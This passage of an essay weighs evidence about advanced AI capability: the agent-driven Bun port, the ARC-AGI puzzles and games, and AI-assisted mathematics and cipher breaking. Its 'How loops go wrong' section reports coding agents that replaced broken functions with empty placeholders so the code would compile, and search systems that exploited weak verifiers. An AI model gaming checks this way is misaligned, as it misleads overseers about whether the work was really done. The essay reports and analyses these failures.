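Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. Bun's existing test suite could catch such errors because it makes over a million separate checks of how Bun behaves. The suite is written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Each failure gave an agent a specific problem to fix, with an error message to start from. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform.

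The test suite turned the vague goal of "works like the old Bun" into many specific checks that software could run. The 11 days do not include the human work of writing that suite. The old program also showed what every part of the new one should do, so in one sense the port was a very large adaptation. It is good evidence that checks make very long tasks feasible, but much weaker evidence about novel problems. A team building something new would first have to decide what the right behaviour was, then write the tests as well as the program.

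Sumner also tried to keep the agents' mistakes from carrying over into the checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for reasons it would fail. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. They were still copies of the same model, so their errors were probably less independent than those of two human reviewers.

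Every test had passed, but Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced and that got past all the checks. All have since been fixed. One came from an instruction inside a debugging check. Zig runs such an instruction in every version of the program, but Rust runs it only in the debugging version, so the fault appeared only in the version that users receive.

### How loops go wrong

An agent works towards whatever its verifier measures, which may differ from what people want. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. He solved the problem by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

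Georgiev and colleagues report a similar "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. A verifier meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere may test it only at a finite number of points. A search can then pass the test by finding a function that is positive at those points and negative between them. This requires no intent to cheat, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring results out of thousands will also keep any that score well because of a flaw in the scoring.

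Weak verifiers cause problems even when they have no obvious loophole. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs evolved to do well on the public tests of a programming contest and scored them on its private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. A long search increases this risk because it gives the system more chances to find a program that scores well on the test by accident.

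A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness eventually has to drop or summarize older material. An agent that forgets which moves it has tried in an ARC-AGI-3 game may have to try them again. In the Bun port, the agents kept shared decisions in files, including a guide to translating common patterns and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Any agent could then follow a decision without having seen the discussion that led to it.

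Agents often repeat wrong ideas even when a record of earlier attempts is available. In the evolutionary runs, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted in an earlier round, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. That figure may overstate the waste, since an old line can be useful again in a new design. The writing experiments give clearer evidence. In 79–90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the agent returned to an earlier draft word for word after a program had listed exactly what was wrong with that draft.

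Old drafts in the prompt might encourage this repetition, so Jiang and colleagues took runs that had started to repeat and removed everything except the current draft and its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B became 42 percentage points more likely to write something new on its next attempt, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. For some other models and tasks, removing the history made repetition worse. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always succeeded with their full histories, which suggests that using a better model prevents this kind of failure more effectively than shortening the history.

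## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

In jobs like the Bun port, an existing program shows what the result should be. The ARC Prize Foundation's three ARC-AGI tests don't provide that kind of help. They consist of puzzles and games that are supposed to be new to the solver and that people can work out without training.

### Grids with a few examples

ARC-AGI-1, which appeared in 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. A simple rule might be that the coloured objects fall to the bottom. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a memorized answer should be useless. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. The puzzles used for official scores are private, and two people who tried them scored 97% and 98%, according to Chollet and colleagues.

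This first test had a weakness unrelated to memory, which was that a computer could solve about half of it by trial and error, without a language model. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) found in *ARC-AGI-2* that the entries to a 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in each puzzle. In one, the solver must cut the grid down to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. If the designers judged that one program could probably solve two puzzles, they treated one as redundant. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. People succeeded in 66% of their attempts at the final puzzles. Neither occupation nor experience with programming,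 mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted who would do well.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game's first level is easy and shows the basics of how the game works. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

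The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing video games. They also considered two of their own games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less.

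To rule out brute force, the designers also measured how often random moves would win. A 2025 preview had shown that random search could beat some of ARC Prize's games. In the final version, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers allowed some lucky wins on opening levels.

More than 450 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions, and they received a session fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, and a single person usually can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the public games, all ten players finished one but only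 2 of 14 finished another. Overall, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The score depends on how many moves a model needs. If the median player who completed a level took *h* moves and the model took *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

A model that takes twice as many moves as the median player therefore scores 25% for the level. The harness stops the model at five times the median, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game has five times the weight of the first. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

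A score of 100% roughly means that a model finished every level in as few moves as the median person who finished it. This is a much higher standard than average human play, because *h* excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From zero to saturation

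GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold over those years. Brute-force search had done much better. Chollet saw these results as support for his view that language models fetch stored programs and cannot build new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 generated six samples per puzzle, totaling about 335,000 tokens. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, or 57 million tokens, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize now puts the cost per puzzle at $26 for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. An earlier estimate for the larger run was $20,000. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. Chollet concluded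 that o3 could recombine what it knew into a new program while working on a puzzle, and guessed that it did so by searching through many possible chains of thought.

The lower-compute run accounted for most of the rise from 5%. The run that gained the other 12 points used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which may also have helped, but nobody tested a version without that training.

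A later version of o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025, which ARC Prize regards as no better than noise. By November 2026 the best models scored over 90%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams with smaller systems passed 85% on the private puzzles in that year's contest. The best of them scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous winner. All the winning systems can run offline, so they don't depend on the large commercial models.

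When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. The models often mistook a new game for Tetris, Sokoban, Breakout or another game they knew, and wasted moves on controls that would have made sense in that game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from the mistake. These failures look very much like retrieval, because the models recalled the wrong game from a superficial resemblance and kept to it despite the evidence on the screen.

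Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists models that do well on the 2025 puzzles but badly on the games:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
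| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have almost the same score on the puzzles but are 70 points apart on the games. A puzzle presents all its evidence at once, while a game player has to choose what to try and remember the results. But some of the gaps may come from the harness instead of the model, as happened with GPT-5.6.

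### Memory, effort and brute force

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost access to the oldest part.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The harness may therefore also have contributed to the failures that ARC Prize analysed in May, since it is hard for a model to keep using a correct theory when its earlier reasoning has been deleted.

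ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that it keeps secret but has to send to the companies' servers. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, once with its standard harness and once with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning state kept | Cost, standard harness | Cost, reasoning state kept |
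|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the standard harness, Astra scored 45 points more at the highest reasoning effort than at "low", presumably because more reasoning before each move partly made up for the loss of its earlier reasoning. (It also scored lower at "low" than at "none", which may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.) When the reasoning state was kept, effort hardly affected the score. Astra scored 34 points more with the reasoning state kept and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

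It is less clear which kind of memory helped, because ARC Prize did not publish separate results for the two changes. At the "none" setting, the model should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The gain there probably came mostly from how the harness handled the history of the game.

The better harness, which kept the reasoning state, was also cheaper at every level of effort. Where both harnesses led to a solution, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. More effort also tended to lower the total cost, perhaps because a model that reasons more before each move wastes fewer moves, and it has to process the history again with every move.

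These results support the claim that near-term AGI would need iterating agents better than the claim that it would need large real-time compute. Astra was an iterating agent, since it won by acting, observing and adjusting over many moves. But it went from 62.7% to 99.9% by keeping the results of computation it had already done, not by doing more. Even so, the cheapest run cost about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus the bonuses.

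In its run at maximum effort with the reasoning state kept, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it did not win by blind trial and error either. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games.

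Astra may still have searched for good moves in its reasoning, which the move count leaves out. In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run code, which it could not do in the official runs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This involved a lot of search, but Astra was searching a model of the game that it first had to infer from play.

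Several outside teams have built harnesses around the same idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that has the agent write a working copy of each game in Python, check it and use it to plan moves. It scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. Another, which coordinates six agents, scored 38.1% for $18,000. The teams reported these scores themselves, and the systems differ in many ways, but a large budget does not guarantee a good result.

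### Reasons to discount the scores

The strongest evidence of contamination comes from the grid puzzles. While ARC Prize was testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the test or its colours, but the model used the right colour for each number. Its training data evidently included ARC material.

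Knowing the colour code does not help a model solve a private puzzle, but its training may have included other material that does. A developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, check the solutions with software, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that millions of such puzzles would cover the possibilities so densely that the model would have little left to work out during the test. The Foundation believes this has happened with both sets of grid puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it.

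If so, many of the private puzzles are not really new to the model, because it has already solved close variants. Finding the right rule from a few examples still takes more than recall, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is then only weak evidence that a model can handle something unfamiliar. Practice could explain why some models score around 80% on the puzzles but under 10% on the games. The gap could also arise because exploring and remembering are separate skills that those models lack.

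Developers could also train on games that imitate the test's. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the two harness settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that does not rule out similar games in the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. The semi-private games could also have leaked. The companies agree not to retain them, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Models from three companies now score above 97%, which could reflect either general progress or a lot of practice.

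Two points count against this. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so a developer making imitations would have to guess what to imitate. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that was not built to test AI and came out after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel to a popular one, so it was far from wholly unfamiliar, but the model cannot have memorized that challenge. Neither point rules out that practice helped Astra. To find out, someone would have to write a new set of games and test the same model on them before any developer could train on them.

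Other critics object to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had kept its reasoning state. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The correction is fair, but the headline overstates the harness's role. Most of the difference between the models remains when both use the same two settings, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with them in July, though that was on the public games.

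Some harnesses do deserve the criticism. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, which help only in games they fit. In an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. His distinction seems right, because letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the game, and people also remember what they were just thinking.

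The games are also much simpler than most work. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every level has a definite way to win. An employee may have to deal with unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds, and may not find out for months whether a decision was right. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept that position after Astra's results. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

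In 2024 Chollet proposed a different sign that AGI has arrived, which is that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and neither is easy for ordinary people. If the next test drops the requirement that tasks be easy for people, it will be a sign that tasks of the kind Chollet described are getting hard to find, at least in a form that fits on a small grid.

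## Problems nobody had solved: mathematics and old ciphers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of mathematical questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists over a thousand of them as open or solved. Bloom called Weil's post, which Weil later deleted, "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed.

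People can also raise a false alarm when they sincerely believe the model worked out the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an LLM had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The model may have rediscovered the result or remembered it, and the proof alone doesn't show which. In early January, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

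A truly unsolved problem is the strongest test of whether a model is just recalling an answer, because there is no answer to memorize, look up or leak. The model could still be recalling methods, since nearly every proof relies on known theorems and techniques. It might apply a remembered technique where nobody had thought to use it. How impressive that is depends on how closely related the technique was to the problem and how much the model still had to work out.

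### Points one unit apart

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by picking a more common distance on the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance equalled 1. On a grid of whole numbers, only four steps from a point have length 1, but twelve have length 5: four straight ones and eight slanting ones, such as 3 across and 4 up. Thirty-six steps have length 65. Longer distances need bigger grids, though, so this method gives about

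*n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must sink towards 1 for every arrangement, and most experts agreed. The model proved that it can stay above 1 by a fixed amount, in arrangements as large as one likes. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the exponent can be 1.014.

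The proof begins with the standard trick of treating the grid points as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Among these numbers 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, a step of length exactly 1. Other primes that split this way give more such steps. But each splits into only two factors, so Erdős had to keep adding larger primes, which made the denominators larger and required bigger grids.

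In some richer number systems, a prime splits into many factors. A system's degree is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its numbers, so *a* + *bi* belongs to a system of degree 2. The model let the degree grow without limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the model's argument so that it needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable system of degree 2*d*, this prime splits into *d* mirror-image pairs of factors. The number of unit steps then grows exponentially with *d*, while the denominators stay the same size.

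However many coordinates a number needs, it is still a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. Suppose we choose *n* = *A*ᵈ of these points, and each has about *B*ᵈ unit steps that lead to other chosen points. Ignoring double counting, the number of pairs is

*A*ᵈ × *B*ᵈ = *n*^(1 + log *B* / log *A*).

If *A* and *B* stay fixed and *B* is above 1, the exponent stays above 1 as *d* grows. In most families of number systems, the numbers spread out as the degree rises, which would cancel the gain. Work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s provides an infinite tower of number systems in which the numbers don't spread out this way.

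Two OpenAI researchers checked the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), and outside mathematicians confirmed it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean version has 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them.

### How original the disproof was

The nine mathematicians acknowledge in their companion remarks that much of the material already existed. Number theorists knew the towers well, coding theorists had used them to build efficient codes, and the method of producing unit steps resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose. The new steps were to let the degree grow without limit and to apply the result to distances in the plane.

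Bloom wrote that he was a little less surprised after learning that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of Erdős's own. He explained that people had missed it because someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what nearly everyone believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems that looked hopeless, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, told Scientific American that AIs can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

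Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, suggested a way to measure the difficulty of a proof. Imagine giving an expert hints, written as a string of bits that is as short as possible. If a string of *k* bits is enough, and the expert then needs time *t* to reconstruct the proof, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ strings. For the unit distance problem, the hints would be few and mostly generic: to look for a counterexample, to generalize the standard construction, and to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution to a related Erdős problem would have needed much longer hints.

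He was relieved that the model had found a disproof rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that are harder to explain away.

Gowers's measure is useful here because it separates the methods from the choice among them. The model's training data probably included all the important methods, but it could not have included the short list of hints about which ones to use, since even 30 bits allow about a billion different lists. Combining known methods in this way is recombination, but it goes well beyond reproducing or lightly adapting a source.

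### Two-thirds of the zeros

In August, an unreleased version of Claude proved a new bound about the Riemann zeta function, a result that is harder to dismiss as a lucky example. The points where this function equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude proved that at least 67.2% do.

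Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains how this happened. Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind the Bun port, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

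Only two of the subagents developed the key ideas. Thirteen others contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. That is a little over half of what OpenAI's o3 used on a single coloured-grid puzzle in its most expensive run of 2024, although the amount of computation per token varies between models.

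Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thinks these helped because Claude had learned from its training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Barreto and Price had noticed something similar with GPT-5.2, which made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. In these cases the training data seems to have held the models back.

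The new bound uses an inequality to combine recent work by several number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. A simpler, related inequality shows that if 100 numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 150, at least 67 of them must be positive, because 100²/150 is about 66.7. Claude applied an inequality of this general kind to an algebraic object in which zeros on the line contribute a positive part and zeros off the line contribute a negative part.

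James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the subject had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one, but he saw no path from it to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's subagents had downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the bound, and nobody had. Tracing where all of a result's methods came from is much harder than establishing that the result is new, and Anthropic later revised its post to credit an earlier mathematician, Aryan, for part of the groundwork.

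### Waves that focus for an instant

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and they had a version of the proof in Lean the next day. A circular ripple can close in on a point and rise to a sharp peak there, but only for an instant. The wave is therefore much less extreme when averaged over a short time than at its peak, and the conjecture specifies how much less. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented the proof.

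The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and people had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Local smoothing is a statement about all waves of a certain kind, so finding one lucky example could not have proved it. In May, Gowers had been relieved not to see a result of this sort.

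### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. His announcement letter describes what each of them did. In a passage that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He also chose the approach. Two quite different ideas had worked together in a simpler "toy setting", and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem.

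The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which the task comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Suppose someone can build a polynomial of degree *D* that is zero at every solution, and zero *m* times over, in the way that (*x* − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros when each counts as often as it repeats, so there can be at most

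*D* / *m*

solutions. The larger the multiplicity *m*, the sharper the limit. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, and this had kept the method from working on the original hypothesis.

In the part of the letter that appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that the toy setting led "us" to consider chains of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift was to stand in for one degree of multiplicity. Claude then proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He counts tens of such moments. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) reads the letter as crediting Claude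 with the whole idea of the chain, but the letter's wording supports crediting Claude only with the chain's length.

Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. His timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about the Stepanov determinant, and ends less than six weeks later. He calls one of the two ideas in the toy setting "already new and shocking". If he means OpenAI's result, part of the direction he gave Claude also came from a model.

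Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have solved it on its own. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* agrees that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage first compared Alpöge to someone who takes the right book off a shelf in a library of every possible book. He then accepted a reader's criticism that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement.

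The closest thing to a control is Sumner's attempt in August, when Claude had only encouragement and made no progress on the hypothesis itself. But that was before OpenAI's October result, and Claude may have improved since. Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered, though nobody can yet tell whether it was necessary or just saved a few months.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean because a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Rubinstein's own checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found no errors. They also covered a 76,000-line rewrite that Anthropic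 staff and Claude posted five days after the original.

It is harder to say what is new in the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said, "We don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Because no new concepts have emerged so far, Marcus thinks the result may not be technically innovative, but nobody has digested the argument yet, so it is too early to tell. In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians were fairly sure the problem needed a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (reported in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Either they were wrong, or the proof contains something of that kind.

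### Letters nobody could read

Historical ciphers test recall in a different way, because their solutions were once known but have been lost. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of them. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (October 2026) that an engineer, Carter Church, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

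Unless somebody had transcribed a forgotten plain copy from an archive, the text of such a letter was in no training set. A solver can still tell when the answer is right, for a reason that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in 1949. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so it takes about 88 bits to specify one. Ordinary English is so predictable that each letter carries about 3.2 bits less than a random letter would. After about

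88 / 3.2 ≈ 28

letters, normally only one key will produce sensible text. Military and diplomatic ciphers often used hundreds of numbers for syllables, words and names, so they require much longer messages, and a number that occurs only once may remain a guess.

Much of the work of deciphering draws on memory. Textbooks explain how to count symbols and exploit common letter pairs, and the solver needs to know a good deal of French. A model that knows the names of Napoleon's marshals will also guess better than one that doesn't. But the solver has to work out the key from the letter itself, and in that respect deciphering resembles the search for 4 litres with two jugs.

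### Failures that nobody announces

When companies announce that a model has solved open problems, they rarely list the ones it failed to solve. OpenAI ran its model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and did not say how many it left unsolved. Where researchers have published full results, the success rates are low. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 conjectures listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved nine of 353, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Most Erdős problems also come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have suited language models better than other areas of mathematics.

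These figures matter a great deal for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem, but they give much less support to the premise that AI only retrieves. If retrieval cannot solve a novel problem, then a system that solved nine did something other than retrieve, regardless of its results on the other 344. Someone defending the premise would have to show that the nine solutions were already in print or closely copied published ones, as with Problem 333.

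The selection objection is also weaker for two of the autumn results. Tomokiyo's list existed before the models solved most of it, so the failures are as easy to count as the successes. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI, a point Mowshowitz quotes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Professional forecasters had given only a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set with million-dollar prizes that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

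Marcus's better objection is that mathematics offers unusually good checks. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people had spent years building. Medicine and business have nothing similar. This is a strong reason not to infer from the Riemann proof that a model could run a clinical trial. The objection applies less directly to the unit distance result, which people checked by reading it after the model had finished. But exact checks may have helped during training, since reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers software can check.

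### A proof without a loop

The models reached the four mathematical results in very different ways:

| | Unit distance (May) | Zeta zeros (August) | Local smoothing (October) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the direction | The model, given the problem | Claude, told to attempt the Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI's models, on a known conjecture | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude |
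| Iteration | One shot, with a chain of thought | 650 failed ideas, then about 60 subagents | Lean version a day after the proof | Less than six weeks of joint work |
| Tools | No search harness | Commands, Python, downloaded papers | Lean | Lean |
| What was new | Number systems of unlimited degree, applied to distances | An inequality that joined two lines of research | A general proof, which also settles Kakeya | Long chains of theta lifts in place of multiplicity |
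| How people checked it | By reading, later also in Lean | By reading and in Lean | In Lean | In Lean, with several independent checkers |

The unit distance result challenges the claim that AGI needs iterating agents. Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. OpenAI says it neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor built a harness to search through proof strategies. A model can therefore solve a famous open problem without taking actions or observing their results.

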